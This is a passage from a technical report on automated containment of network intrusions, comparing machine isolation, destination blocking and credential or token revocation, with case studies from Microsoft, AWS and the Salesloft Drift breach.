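Fast containment depends on an early alarm, which often doesn't come. If an intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days, the median Mandiant reports, removing a 20-minute approval shortens the intruder's time inside by about 0.1%. In the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers 44% of the time, from their own staff or systems 41% of the time, and from outsiders 15% of the time. Attackers usually announce themselves after they have stolen or encrypted something, so in most of that 44%, containment was not waiting for a person's decision.

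Those percentages don't show whether an earlier alarm had gone unread. If one had, the delay came from waiting for review, and automatic action might have helped after all. CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, because intruders used valid credentials and approved connections. An alarm about a valid login is easy to leave for later and takes longer to judge.

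ARTEX and similar tools are noisy, so defenders may detect them quickly. The largest avoidable delays would then be the time an alert waits in the queue and the time someone takes to decide what to do. For now, this strengthens the case for automatic action. If later tools become quiet enough to go unnoticed for days, better detection will matter more than faster approval.

The number of attacks matters as well as their speed, since more alarms mean a longer queue. In the standard model of a queue with one analyst, where arrivals and handling times vary at random, the average wait is *λ* / (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)) hours, where *λ* is the number of alarms arriving per hour and *μ* is the number the analyst can handle per hour. If an analyst can handle six alarms an hour and receives four, alarms wait 20 minutes on average. If the number of alarms rises by 30%, the average wait rises to 65 minutes.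 If it doubles, the analyst never catches up. In practice, teams look at the worst alarms first, which protects the urgent cases as long as the software ranks them correctly.

### Attacks that containment interrupted

Microsoft describes an attack in June 2023 in which automatic containment had little time to work. Criminals using Akira ransomware entered the network of an industrial engineering organisation on a Sunday evening. They worked mostly from devices that did not run Microsoft's endpoint agent, but their activity on servers that did run it set off several alarms. The software flagged a user account as controlled by the attackers and contained it on every protected device.

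About half an hour after the activity began, the attackers used the account to try to encrypt devices over the network. According to Microsoft, none of the protected devices were encrypted. The attackers tried again later that day with other stolen accounts, and the software contained those too.

With the invented delays used above, duty staff would have needed a clear alarm within the first nine minutes to do as well. An engineer on call could not have done as well. The repeated attempts would also have made case-by-case approval awkward, because each new account would have needed another decision that evening.

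The attack on the medical research laboratory two months later began at about four on a Friday morning, when few people would have been at work. The attackers had taken over a dormant administrator account with control over the whole Windows network. Once the software contained the account, they could no longer use it to explore the network, but they still had open sessions on two servers. The laboratory's security team had to end those sessions and disable the account centrally.

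The Akira case is better evidence than the laboratory case because the attackers tried to encrypt the devices and failed, whereas nobody can know how far the attackers at the laboratory would have got. But both accounts come from Microsoft, which sells the product and chose successes to write about, and neither has a control group. The engineering organisation had some devices without the agent, which could have provided a rough comparison, but Microsoft doesn't report what happened to them.

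Some organisations run containment software in a trial mode that records what it would have done but takes no action. A vendor could, in principle, make a better comparison between intrusions at these organisations and similar intrusions where the software acted. The groups might still differ, because organisations that trust the software to act may also have better staff or backups. Simulated networks avoid that problem, since researchers can repeat the same attack with and without containment, but these networks have no real users whose work a wrong action would disrupt.

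More recent support comes from Mandiant's investigators, who consider it significantly more effective to stop an attack while it affects a single system than to recover from what follows. This is a professional judgement based on a year of cases. They had no comparison group and did not estimate how much damage early action prevents.

Changes in ransomware make the judgement more plausible now than it was in 2023. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups increasingly attack backups and the systems that manage logins, so that victims can't restore their data without paying. Containing the intruder before this stage preserves an organisation's means of recovery; after it, the organisation may be unable to rebuild from backups even if it stops the encryption halfway.

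The same groups also attack hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer. Attackers can disable all of those machines at once by encrypting the underlying storage, so the time budget's assumption that files are lost steadily no longer holds. Hypervisors often can't run an endpoint agent, so containment that depends on one has to stop intruders on an ordinary computer before they reach the hypervisor, as Microsoft's software did at the laboratory.

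## Isolating one workload or blocking one destination

Software can isolate a machine by changing settings on the machine itself, on neighbouring machines or in the network between them. Each method leaves different gaps, so a machine that the security console lists as isolated may still have a working connection to the intruder. Blocking a destination is a smaller step, because the machine stays in use and only loses access to one outside address, site or application.

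### Isolation by the machine's own agent

When an endpoint agent receives an isolation command, it makes the operating system drop all network traffic except connections on a short list. The list includes the agent's connection to its management service, which also carries the command to end the isolation.

Security staff have isolated machines this way for years. In May 2026 Microsoft released a preview in which its attack disruption system does so automatically. The system isolates a device when Microsoft's software finds with high confidence that an intruder is using the device as an active foothold. The company's threshold is 99% precision. Its earlier measures worked best against stolen accounts, but blocking an account does little about malicious code already running on a laptop.

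Microsoft illustrates the new action with an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program called mshta.exe to fetch more code from the attacker's server. Two detection systems raised alarms at 09:23:20. At 09:25:02 the software selected isolation because the attack was already running code on one machine and showed no sign of spreading. It began isolating the machine 14 seconds later and finished at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alarms.

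The isolation procedure took 12 of those seconds, while analysing the alarms took 102. The time budget in the previous section treated the software's decision as instant, which slightly underestimated the delay. A larger delay came before the alarms. Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker's code may have been on the laptop for almost an hour, and it had already prepared to survive a restart. Microsoft saw no attempt to spread before the isolation, so it is unclear whether the isolation prevented one.

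Isolation cuts a program's connections but doesn't stop the program. Ransomware on an isolated laptop can keep encrypting the laptop's own disk, although it can no longer reach the file server.

The management connection can also fail. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that if a laptop sends all its traffic through a VPN, its agent can't reach Microsoft's service after isolation. Administrators then can't monitor the laptop or get the release command to it. Microsoft recommends routing the agent's traffic outside the VPN. Devices that reach the internet through a web proxy, an intermediate server that relays requests, may not recover from full isolation.

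If a laptop is off when the service sends the isolation command, the service retries for three days and then stops. On Linux, isolation ends if an administrator adds or changes a rule in iptables, the system's packet filter. An intruder with administrator rights could presumably end isolation the same way on purpose.

One way to limit automatic isolation is to exempt a device completely by placing it in a group with no automated response. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, this also affects automatic investigation of those devices. The intermediate "semi" settings require approval for some or all file repairs, but attack disruption can still contain devices with these settings without approval.

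The second way is selective isolation, which keeps chosen programs or destinations reachable. According to trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, automatic isolation by default follows any such exceptions that an organisation has defined for manual use. Someone may have added an exception years ago so that a colleague could keep using a messaging program while an analyst watched. That exception now also applies when nobody is watching, and an intruder may be able to use it. amibarayev (2025) warns in *Maintain connectivity for essential services with selective network isolation* that any exclusion weakens the isolation.

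### Isolation by neighbouring machines

Printers, cameras and forgotten laptops often have no agent to carry out a command. Microsoft's "contain device" action has other machines block them instead. An analyst or the attack disruption system marks the suspect device, and Microsoft's service sends its details to the machines that run the agent, which then refuse traffic to and from it. Because those machines enforce the block, the intruder can't lift it from the suspect device.

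Under "contain device", the suspect device can still reach the internet and any neighbour without an agent. trackr.live gives the example of a compromised laptop in a coffee shop with no protected machines nearby. "Contain device" achieves nothing until the laptop returns to the office, whereas "isolate device" works at once if the laptop has an agent.

The details of which device to block can also take up to five minutes to reach neighbouring devices, which is slow compared with the fastest intrusions. If the blocked device changes its network address, the agents block the new address and release the old one, which can take up to another five minutes. Microsoft recommends containing no more than 100 devices at a time, because larger numbers may slow down the machines doing the blocking.

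Containment can mistakenly affect more than the suspect device if another device is using the same address, or if the suspect is a router that the protected machines need to reach everything else. In both cases Microsoft's console warns the analyst, who can decide whether to continue. When software acts alone, no one reads the warning before the action, so an automatic system needs the same checks to be able to stop the action.

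### Isolation by cloud firewall rules

A cloud provider enforces firewall rules around a virtual server. AWS calls a set of these rules a security group. Replacing a server's normal group with one that allows no traffic isolates the server. An intruder who controls only the server can't undo this, but one who has also stolen credentials for the cloud account may be able to.

AWS provides a prepared script for this. It first checks that the server still exists and saves its current security groups to a storage area. If the server belongs to a group whose size AWS adjusts automatically, the script puts it on standby. Otherwise the group, which normally replaces servers that fail their health checks, could delete the isolated server along with the evidence. The script then applies a temporary security group that allows all incoming traffic, followed by the restrictive one. It can also copy the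 server.

Isolating a cloud server can involve briefly opening it to all traffic, because cloud firewalls usually track connections they have already allowed. AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* explains that changing a rule doesn't immediately interrupt tracked connections, so an intruder who is already connected can stay connected. But AWS doesn't normally track traffic under rules that allow everything in both directions, and it cuts an untracked connection as soon as someone removes the rule that allowed it. An answer in AWS re:Post's *How to isolate an EC2 instance?* describes applying fully open rules to turn the existing connections into untracked ones, then deleting those rules to cut them. For a short period, the firewall lets more traffic reach the server than before.

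The trick does not work on connections that pass through certain services, because AWS always tracks those connections. The services include load balancers and NAT gateways, which let servers without a public address reach the internet. A compromised server on an internal network may well be connected to its attacker through a NAT gateway. On most types of AWS server, a tracked connection lasts until it has been idle for five days, unless the customer has set a shorter limit. On the newest types, the default is 350 seconds. Malware that sends a message every few minutes could keep its connection open under either limit.

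AWS suggests cutting these connections at once with a network access control list, a set of rules that keeps no record of earlier connections. But the list applies to the whole subnet, the section of the network that contains the server. If 40 other servers share the subnet, a rule that blocks all traffic isolates them too. A responder can limit the rule to the intruder's address, if it's known, or set up an empty subnet in advance for suspect machines.

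Other providers handle open connections differently. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, new firewall rules affect only new connections. According to Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect*, changes to incoming rules also apply to existing connections, but changes to outgoing rules don't. A company that uses several clouds can't assume that one containment script has the same effect in each.

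AWS security groups do not filter requests to Amazon's own name server, so an isolated workload can still send them even when its security group blocks all other traffic. Attackers sometimes hide data in these requests, which the name server forwards to a domain they control. AWS sells a separate firewall to filter these requests.

### Isolation in a container cluster

A container is a package that holds a program and the files it needs. Large services run many copies of the same container, and software called an orchestrator starts, stops and replaces them. In Kubernetes, the most widely used orchestrator, containers run in small groups called pods, and each pod has labels such as "app=shop". One component sends customers' requests to pods with that label, and another counts the pods and starts a new one if there are too few.

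Responders can use the labels to isolate a pod without stopping the service:

1. Before any incident, they create a network policy that denies all incoming and outgoing traffic for pods labelled "quarantine".
2. When an alarm identifies a pod, the responder or the software adds that label and removes "app=shop".
3. Kubernetes stops sending customers' requests to the pod and, finding one shop pod missing, starts a fresh copy.
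4. The suspect pod keeps running without a network, and investigators can examine it.

If the software removes the pod's old label before the quarantine policy exists, customers are safe from the pod but the intruder still has a connection.

This is the least disruptive of the four methods when it works, because customers may not notice it. But Kubernetes combines the permissions from all network policies that apply to a pod, so a quarantined pod can still contact a database if another policy allows all pods to. The policies also have no effect unless the cluster's networking software enforces them, and whether they cut existing connections depends on that software. They don't block traffic between a pod and the computer it runs on, so they offer little protection if the intruder is trying to break out of the container.

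The replacement is clean only in that it starts from the original package. It has the same flaw that let the intruder in, and often the same passwords, so the intruder may break into it minutes later. If the package contains malicious code, every new copy does too. The method also doesn't suit a database whose pod has a fixed name and its own disk, because Kubernetes can't start the replacement while the suspect pod holds them.

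If the alarm was false and someone undoes the isolation by restoring the pod's old label, there is one pod too many. Kubernetes then deletes one, which may be the pod just restored. Customers lose nothing, but any evidence or unfinished work inside the deleted pod disappears.

### Blocking one destination

Much malware depends on an outside server to send instructions or receive stolen data. Blocking connections to that server can disrupt an intruder on compromised machines that nobody has identified yet, while employees keep working.

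The simplest method is to block the server's numerical address in the organisation's firewall. However, a single address often serves thousands of unrelated websites. Content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and large cloud services put many customers behind the same addresses. Blocking one address to stop an intruder can therefore also cut off a supplier's ordering page and a payment service. Blocking a whole range of addresses is worse. In April 2018 Russia's communications regulator blocked millions of Amazon and Google cloud addresses to try to stop the messaging service Telegram. Unrelated services failed, and many users could still reach Telegram.

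The organisation's own traffic records show who else a block would affect. If only the suspect laptop has contacted an address in the past month, blocking that address is unlikely to disrupt anything else, except perhaps a program that runs once a quarter. If 400 employees contacted it yesterday, the address probably belongs to a shared service, and the software should look for a narrower measure. Cloud providers also reassign addresses that customers give up, so a block without an expiry may stop an innocent business long after the intruder has moved.

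Blocking a domain name avoids most of the shared-address problem. Before connecting to a site, a computer looks up the site's address on a name server. The organisation's name server can return no address for the attacker's domain, or return the address of a server the defenders run. The second option also produces evidence, since any machine that contacts the defenders' server may be infected.

Malware can avoid a domain block by using a numerical address or an outside name server. A computer also stores recent lookup results for a time, so it may still have the old address, and connections that are already open no longer need the name. Intruders often store tools and stolen files on popular file-sharing or software-development sites, and blocking the whole domain also stops everyone's legitimate use of the site.

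For those cases, some firewalls can identify an application from the pattern of its traffic, whatever address it uses. An organisation could block a remote-control program everywhere except on its support staff's computers. However, the firewall has to inspect some traffic before it can identify the application, and encryption can make the identification unreliable. If the intruder uses the same program as the support staff, exempting the staff's computers leaves a gap, but blocking the program there too may stop the staff from helping.

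An endpoint agent can also prevent applications from starting. Microsoft's "restrict app execution" allows only files signed with a Microsoft-issued certificate to run, which stops much malware but also a great deal of ordinary business software from other companies. It affects only one machine, but it blocks far more than a single named program. A signature check is also weak against attacks that use Microsoft-signed tools such as mshta.exe, unless the policy also restricts the scripts those tools run.

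### When the target is a name server or login server

All these methods are riskier when other machines depend on the target. If the organisation's only name server loses its connection, employees can't open websites or find internal services by name. Isolating the only domain controller, the login server of a Windows network, stops people from logging in. Isolating a DHCP server, which gives computers their network addresses, may cause no trouble for hours, because computers keep their current addresses for a set period. An automatic check five minutes after the isolation would find nothing wrong, but computers would later start to lose their connections one after another.

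Isolating a server that runs a hypervisor, such as Microsoft's Hyper-V, also cuts off every virtual machine on it.

Microsoft limits automatic full isolation to employees' workstations. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) explains that fully isolating domain controllers, name servers or DHCP servers could disrupt the business. For these, the software identifies the server's role and blocks only particular network ports and directions of traffic. For example, a domain controller might still check logins but be unable to open remote desktop sessions on other machines.

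This protects the service but leaves the intruder on one of the most valuable machines in the network, where they aren't contained if they can work through the traffic still permitted. The measure also depends on organisations having marked their critical machines correctly. trackr.live advises them to check this, since the software may otherwise treat a critical machine as an ordinary workstation or fail to act. If a second name server or domain controller were ready to take over, responders could isolate the first one fully.

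### Preserving evidence

Unlike a shutdown, isolation doesn't erase a machine's memory, but programs keep running and overwriting it, and some malware deletes itself when it loses contact with its server.

A user whose network connection suddenly fails is likely to restart the computer, which erases the memory that isolation was supposed to protect. Windows shows users a message about the isolation, but macOS and Linux don't, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. A phone call or text message asking the user to leave the computer on would take little effort.

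Microsoft's agent can collect an investigation package from an isolated device. On Windows, the package includes the running processes, current network connections, recently used programs, scheduled tasks and the security log. Collection may fail if the device has a low battery or a metered connection. The package doesn't include a full copy of the device's memory, so investigators who need hidden code or encryption keys from memory have to copy the memory separately.

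In a cloud, a copy of a server's disks doesn't include its memory either. AWS's standard command for making a server image restarts the server first unless the operator chooses otherwise, so responders should capture the memory before running the command. Some AWS servers also have temporary disks, which are erased if someone stops, hibernates or deletes the server, according to AWS re:Post, so a responder who stops a server to preserve it may destroy the files the intruder was using.

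Some evidence is available only before isolation. An analyst who watches a connection may learn which server the attacker uses and what commands the attacker sends through it. Software can save a list of current connections in a second or two before cutting them, but waiting longer to watch the intruder loses some of the speed that makes automatic action worthwhile.

### Rolling back a network change

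To allow rollback, the software has to record the existing settings before it changes them, because allowing all traffic again isn't the same as restoring them. For a firewall, the record includes the old rules, which machines they applied to, and the time and reason for the change. It should be stored where the intruder can't alter it. AWS's script saves it outside the server and checks whether the storage area is open to the public.

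By default, the script does a dry run, in which it reports what it would do without changing anything. This is sensible for testing, but in an emergency, a responder who forgets to change the setting will receive a detailed report while the server remains connected. AWS's documentation also calls the reverse operation both "Release" and "Restore", although the script accepts only "Restore". Staff should rehearse using the script so that they discover such problems before an emergency.

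According to Kaspersky's *Configuring the duration of automatic network isolation*, a machine isolated by one of the company's scans stays isolated for five hours by default, and administrators can change the duration. Microsoft's automatic isolation also has a time limit, but the company's overview doesn't give its length.

An expiry limits the damage from a mistaken isolation, but it also releases infected machines. If 99 of every 100 isolations are correct, as Microsoft's precision figure suggests, and nobody reviews them before they expire, the expiry corrects one mistake and reconnects 99 compromised machines. A five-hour isolation that starts on a Friday evening ends that night, when the intruder may be waiting and the security team may not be at work. A safer design alerts somebody well before the expiry and lets that person extend the isolation. Automatic release without review makes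 more sense when the alarm is often wrong or the machine is badly needed.

Restoring the settings is usually quick, but it can fail. AWS warns that its script may leave a server in an inconsistent state and gives instructions for repairing the settings by hand. The saved settings may also be out of date, so if an engineer tightened the server's normal rules during the isolation, restoring the old version undoes that change. For isolated Windows machines that stop responding, Microsoft offers a script that forces their release. It works only on the machine it was made for and expires after three days, and someone has to copy it there without using the network.

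The timing of the release is a security decision. Microsoft advises staff to assess the risk and finish the investigation before the release, because the attacker could otherwise resume. The QNET laptop, for instance, might have restarted the attacker's code as soon as it was back online.

The last step is to check that the service has returned. Microsoft's console can show whether a containment measure is still active, but this confirms only the setting. A better test repeats what users do, such as logging in, opening a shared file or placing a test order. Machines that depended on the target need checking too, since a program that lost its database connection may not reconnect until somebody restarts it. Checks on a DHCP server have to continue for hours.

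### What a release can't restore

AWS re:Post's *Support Automation Workflow (SAW) Runbook* calls AWS's isolation procedure "reversible" and says it avoids disrupting critical workloads. But it also warns that the procedure could make workloads unavailable and that restoration may fail, so here too "reversible" describes only the setting, not the consequences of changing it.

Some losses build up steadily, such as the working time an employee loses while a laptop is isolated, and ending the isolation quickly limits them. The usual claim that isolation is reversible is closest to true for these losses.

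Other losses depend on a deadline. If a company must send its payments to the bank by 16:00, isolating the payments computer from 15:50 to 16:10 means suppliers go unpaid that day. Isolating it for five hours overnight might do no harm. Software therefore can't reliably estimate the harm from the duration alone.

Safety functions are harder still, because the harm depends on chance. A workstation that displays alarms from patients' monitors, or a server that passes on warnings from gas detectors, might carry an alarm that matters once every 1,000 hours on average. If these alarms arrive at random, isolating the machine for five hours has about a 0.5% chance of blocking at least one. Nearly every isolation would appear harmless afterwards, but over 200 of them the organisation should expect to miss one alarm, and reconnecting the machine would not deliver it in time.

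Limiting automatic isolation to workstations is only a rough protection against this, because some workstations have these roles. trackr.live suggests exempting machines such as a tablet in an operating theatre or a workstation on a trading floor, where even a rare mistake would be unacceptable. But exemption leaves an infected machine connected. A hospital could instead have a second screen show the same alarms, or have nurses check the patients directly, and let software isolate the machine once that substitute is in place.

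## Revoking one credential

Isolating a laptop does not stop an intruder from using a password or token already copied from it, because the copy works from other computers. Defenders have to make the services that accept the credential refuse it. A password change takes effect at the next login, but a service may keep accepting a revoked token for more than an hour.

### From login to access token

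Many cloud services use a standard called OAuth 2.0 to let people and programs in. An employee logs in once, usually with a password and a second factor such as a code from a phone. The identity provider then gives the employee's program, for example an email client, an access token that opens the mailbox and a refresh token. The refresh token can't open the mailbox, but the program can exchange it for a new access token when the old one expires. In Microsoft's system, a refresh token lasts 14 days or more and an access token 60 to 90 minutes, according to *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold* (Mohammad, 2024). The employee may therefore go two weeks without logging in again while the email client keeps renewing its access token.

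The identity provider can refuse each renewal, and it does so if an administrator has disabled the account. Between renewals, the mail server often doesn't need the provider, because many access tokens contain the user's identity, permissions and expiry time, with a digital signature from the issuer. The server checks the signature and expiry time itself. This is fast, and mail keeps working during an outage at the identity provider, but the server will also accept an unexpired token from a user whose access an administrator revoked five minutes ago. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes an administrator who suspects an attack, disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. Any access token the attacker already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

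The time budget earlier in this report allowed one minute to execute a command, but for a self-contained token, execution can take longer than the 20-minute approval that vendors complain about. An organisation that automates the decision without speeding up execution may have removed only the shorter delay.

The standard request for revoking a token is poorly suited to containing an intrusion. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) require issuers to support it for refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. They wrote it mainly for users who log out or uninstall an app, and they state that it isn't, in general, a countermeasure against token theft. The request must include the token itself and come from the program that received it, whereas a security team may know only whose token the intruder has. The issuer also returns the same success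 code whether it has just revoked the token or the token was never valid. A containment script that submits a garbled token will report success, so the team can be sure the right token was revoked only when the service refuses it. An IETF draft proposes a request better suited to emergencies, which would revoke all of one user's tokens and require a new login.

### Closing the gap

The simplest remedy is a shorter lifetime. If access tokens last five minutes, a revoked one works for at most five minutes more. But shorter lifetimes make services depend more heavily on the identity provider. Suppose 10,000 employees each use five services. With one-hour tokens the provider handles about 14 renewals a second, and with five-minute tokens about 167. If the provider fails for ten minutes, everyone using five-minute tokens is locked out, while only about a sixth of the one-hour tokens expire. Microsoft's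 *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less pleasant and less reliable without eliminating the risk.

A service can instead check a token with the issuer each time somebody presents it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defined a common format for this check. The issuer replies that the token is active, usually with its permissions and expiry time, or just that it isn't. Revocation then takes effect at the next use. But a busy service may receive thousands of requests a second, so designers often let it store each reply, and a revoked token can keep working until the stored reply expires. Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems store no replies and accept the extra traffic. Designers of such a system also have to decide what it does when the issuer doesn't reply, because refusing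 everyone turns a fault at the issuer into an outage, while accepting everyone lets the intruder in.

The third approach is for the issuer to notify services when something changes. In 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, approved a common set of messages for this. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for a revoked session, a changed credential, a device that no longer meets the organisation's rules and several other events. A revocation message can cover a single session or every session of one user on one device, so defenders can cut off a stolen laptop without logging its owner out of a phone. It can also record whether an administrator, the user or an automatic policy started the action, and include an explanation for the user. Products vary in what they support. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability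 Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for exchanging three of these events, but doesn't require a product to support every use.

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation works this way between its identity provider and services such as Exchange, Teams and SharePoint. When an administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens, the identity provider sends Exchange an event. The next time somebody presents that user's access token, Exchange rejects it, although it hasn't expired. The program then has to request a new token from the identity provider, which requires a fresh login. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

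In exchange, Microsoft lets these access tokens last up to 28 hours, and says this makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) expresses doubt that longer lifetimes are a good thing. A rough calculation supports the doubt. Suppose a stolen token is halfway through its life when the administrator revokes it. A one-hour token then works for another 30 minutes. A 28-hour token works for another 15 minutes if the signal arrives after the longest delay Microsoft mentions, and for another 14 hours if the signal has no effect. If 2% of signals have no effect, the average for the long tokens is 31.5 minutes, slightly worse than the 30 minutes for one-hour tokens without signals.

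Nobody has published that percentage, but Microsoft's documentation lists several cases where signals don't work fully. Continuous access evaluation doesn't support guest accounts. SharePoint responds when an account is disabled but not when a user is marked as high-risk, so software that only raises a user's risk level may leave the intruder able to read files. Someone editing a document with colleagues may keep access until they close it. Removing a user from a group may not take effect for up to a day, so it is a poor way to contain an intruder.

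| Method | How long a revoked access token can work | What the method depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Let a self-contained token expire | 60 to 90 minutes in Microsoft's system | Only the clock |
| Shorten the lifetime | The lifetime chosen | An identity provider that can handle frequent renewals |
| Ask the issuer at each use | No time, or as long as the service stores an answer | An issuer that answers every request |
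| Send event signals | Up to 15 minutes in Microsoft's system, but up to 28 hours if a signal has no effect | Support in the services and the user's programs |

Binding a token to one device reduces the need for revocation, because a copy won't work on another computer. Office 365 for IT Pros recommends binding alongside event signals, to stop attackers from exchanging stolen refresh tokens for access tokens. Binding is little help against an intruder who works from the employee's own laptop.

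Windows networks that run their own login servers have a similar gap, because their equivalent of an access token, a service ticket, lasts ten hours by default. Microsoft has an automatic measure that blocks a compromised user on every protected device. This avoids the gap because each device refuses the user, whatever tickets the intruder holds.

### Role sessions in the cloud

Cloud providers often attach permissions to roles instead of people. On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. AWS checks that the requester may use the role, then issues temporary credentials for a session. The session lasts an hour by default, but the customer can choose a length between 15 minutes and 12 hours. If an intruder used a long-lived key to start a session, deactivating the key doesn't end the session.

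The usual remedy is a command that adds a rule to the role, denying every request made with credentials issued before that moment. Sessions that start later still work. If 30 programs share the role, all 30 lose access until they fetch new credentials. Some do so at once, but a program that keeps its credentials until they are about to expire may fail for hours unless somebody restarts it. A narrower rule can deny one session by name, provided the programs don't all use the same session name.

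An intruder who can still take on the role starts a new session, which the rule permits. Responders therefore also have to cut off the intruder's access to the role, by changing who may use it or by isolating the server that the intruder controls. That server is a likely source of access because cloud servers supply their role's credentials to programs running on them.

This form of revocation is unusually easy to undo. The rule blocks the old credentials without destroying them, so after a false alarm staff can delete the rule, and any session that hasn't expired will work again.

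### Service accounts and shared keys

A program that uses a service account often proves its identity with a key, a long secret stored in its settings. These keys may never expire, and if one stops working, nobody is there to log the program in again. People also copy keys. An engineer who needs the stock database for a new report may reuse the website's key because getting a new one takes a week.

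Suppose a retailer uses the same key for its website, its warehouse scanners, a nightly accounting job and a quarterly tax export. An intruder steals the website's copy, and software revokes the key. The website and scanners fail within minutes, and the accounting job fails that night. The tax export fails up to three months later, when staff may have forgotten the incident. If each system had its own key, revoking the stolen one would have disrupted only the website.

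NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on accounts used by software, advises security teams to record each token's workload, owner, purpose and expected lifetime, a practice called dependency mapping. A team can start with the provider's logs, which usually show when a key was last used and from which addresses, then search program code and settings for copies and ask the owners. But several programs behind one address look like a single user in the logs, and 30 days of records will probably miss a quarterly job. Disabling the key for ten minutes on a quiet morning, with engineers watching, can reveal users missing from the logs, though it won't catch a quarterly job such as the tax export either.

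Engineers can replace a shared key without an outage by letting the old and new keys overlap:

1. They create a second key for the same account. AWS allows two keys per user, which makes this possible.
2. They move each program to the new key and check that it works.
3. They watch the logs until no legitimate program uses the old key.
4. They disable the old key and wait long enough for rare jobs to run.
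5. They delete it.

This suits routine maintenance, but during an intrusion the stolen key keeps working until the fourth step, which may be weeks away. Responders can disable the key at once and accept the outage, or they can restrict it during the overlap, for example by accepting it only from the retailer's own addresses and removing its permission to export whole tables. The website and the scanners then keep working, and an intruder elsewhere on the internet loses access. If the intruder is operating from the website's server, the address rule doesn't help, and the damage depends on the key's remaining permissions.

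This kind of restriction is often better suited to automatic use than revocation, but software can apply it only if someone has already recorded the legitimate addresses.

### How each action is undone

Software already takes some actions on user accounts automatically. Microsoft's attack disruption can disable accounts and, in a preview, act on accounts in Okta and AWS. In July 2026 Blackpoint Cyber introduced an AI agent that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts without waiting for a person, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Products and news reports often group such actions as "revoking access", but undoing them after a false alarm takes different steps.

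| Action | What it stops | How staff correct a mistake | What they can't get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | New logins and token renewals | Re-enable the account | Work missed in the meantime |
| End sessions | Continued use of existing logins | The user logs in again | Unsaved work |
| Revoke a token | One program's access | A user or administrator authorises the program again | The old token |
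| Rotate a key | Anything still using the old key | Supply the new key, or reactivate the old one if it still exists | A deleted key |
| Delete an identity | All use of the account | Restore it within the provider's recovery period | After that, the identity and the permissions tied to it |

Re-enabling an account takes one command, but access may not return immediately. According to Microsoft, the change typically takes 15 minutes to reach SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes to reach Exchange. If software suspends an employee's account by mistake and an analyst corrects the error a minute later, the employee may still be without email for over half an hour. Any estimate of the harm from a false alarm should include this delay.

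Suspension can also end too early. Some organisations run software that regularly checks that every current employee has an active account. Microsoft warns that such software could re-enable an account that attack disruption has just disabled, while the attack is still going on. The software would be working as intended, because the account the intruder is using belongs to a current employee.

A program whose token has been revoked has to get a new one, and if the issuer has also cancelled the underlying permission, somebody has to grant it again. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe this as a small matter in which the program prompts the user, which is true of a phone app. But a program that copies invoices between two companies at night has no user to prompt, and the administrator who authorised it may have left. It stays broken until somebody notices, finds out who has the authority to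 approve it again, and logs in on its behalf.

Deletion is the least suitable action for automatic use. Microsoft keeps a deleted user account for 30 days, and Google Cloud can often restore a deleted service account within the same period. After that, creating a new account with the old name usually doesn't bring back the old permissions, because systems grant them to a hidden identifier, not the name. Suspending the account stops new logins just as well and preserves its settings and history for investigators.

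### When the intruder has another way in

Revoking one credential works if the intruder has only that one. An intruder who has stolen an access token may also have the refresh token, and one who knows the password can log in again and get new tokens of both kinds. Some intruders prepare for revocation by creating another key, registering their own phone as a second factor or authorising an app to read the victim's mail, all of which can survive a password change.

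The order of the steps therefore matters. If responders end a user's sessions first and change the password ten minutes later, the intruder has ten minutes to log in again. It is safer to suspend the account, replace the password, remove any keys, phones and apps that the user doesn't recognise, end all sessions and only then re-enable the account. Software can suspend the account within seconds, but the user is usually needed to identify which keys, phones and apps are theirs.

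An intruder who can still reach the place where credentials are stored can steal the new ones too. If malicious code is still running on the laptop, for example, it can steal the next token, so responders need to isolate or clean the machine before its owner logs in again. Changing a password may also leave an intruder connected, because many databases check the password only when a program connects.

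Any credentials the intruder found while using the first one may also need to be revoked. Employees paste passwords into support tickets and keys into shared documents, and an intruder who could read those for a week may have collected dozens. Replacing every credential in the organisation would deal with all of them, but it would be far more disruptive.

### The Salesloft Drift case

In August 2025 an intruder used tokens stolen from one supplier, Salesloft, to take data from hundreds of companies. Salesloft makes software for sales teams and owned Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many Drift customers had connected the chatbot to Salesforce, where they kept their own customer records. Each connection had its own OAuth tokens, which Drift stored.

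According to Mandiant's findings, published in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June, then got into Drift's systems on AWS and took the tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. CyberScoop quoted Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group as saying that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

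On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This affected every customer with that connection, whether or not the intruder had used that customer's tokens. To restore the connection, an administrator disconnected Salesforce in Drift's settings, reconnected it and logged in, which took a few minutes.

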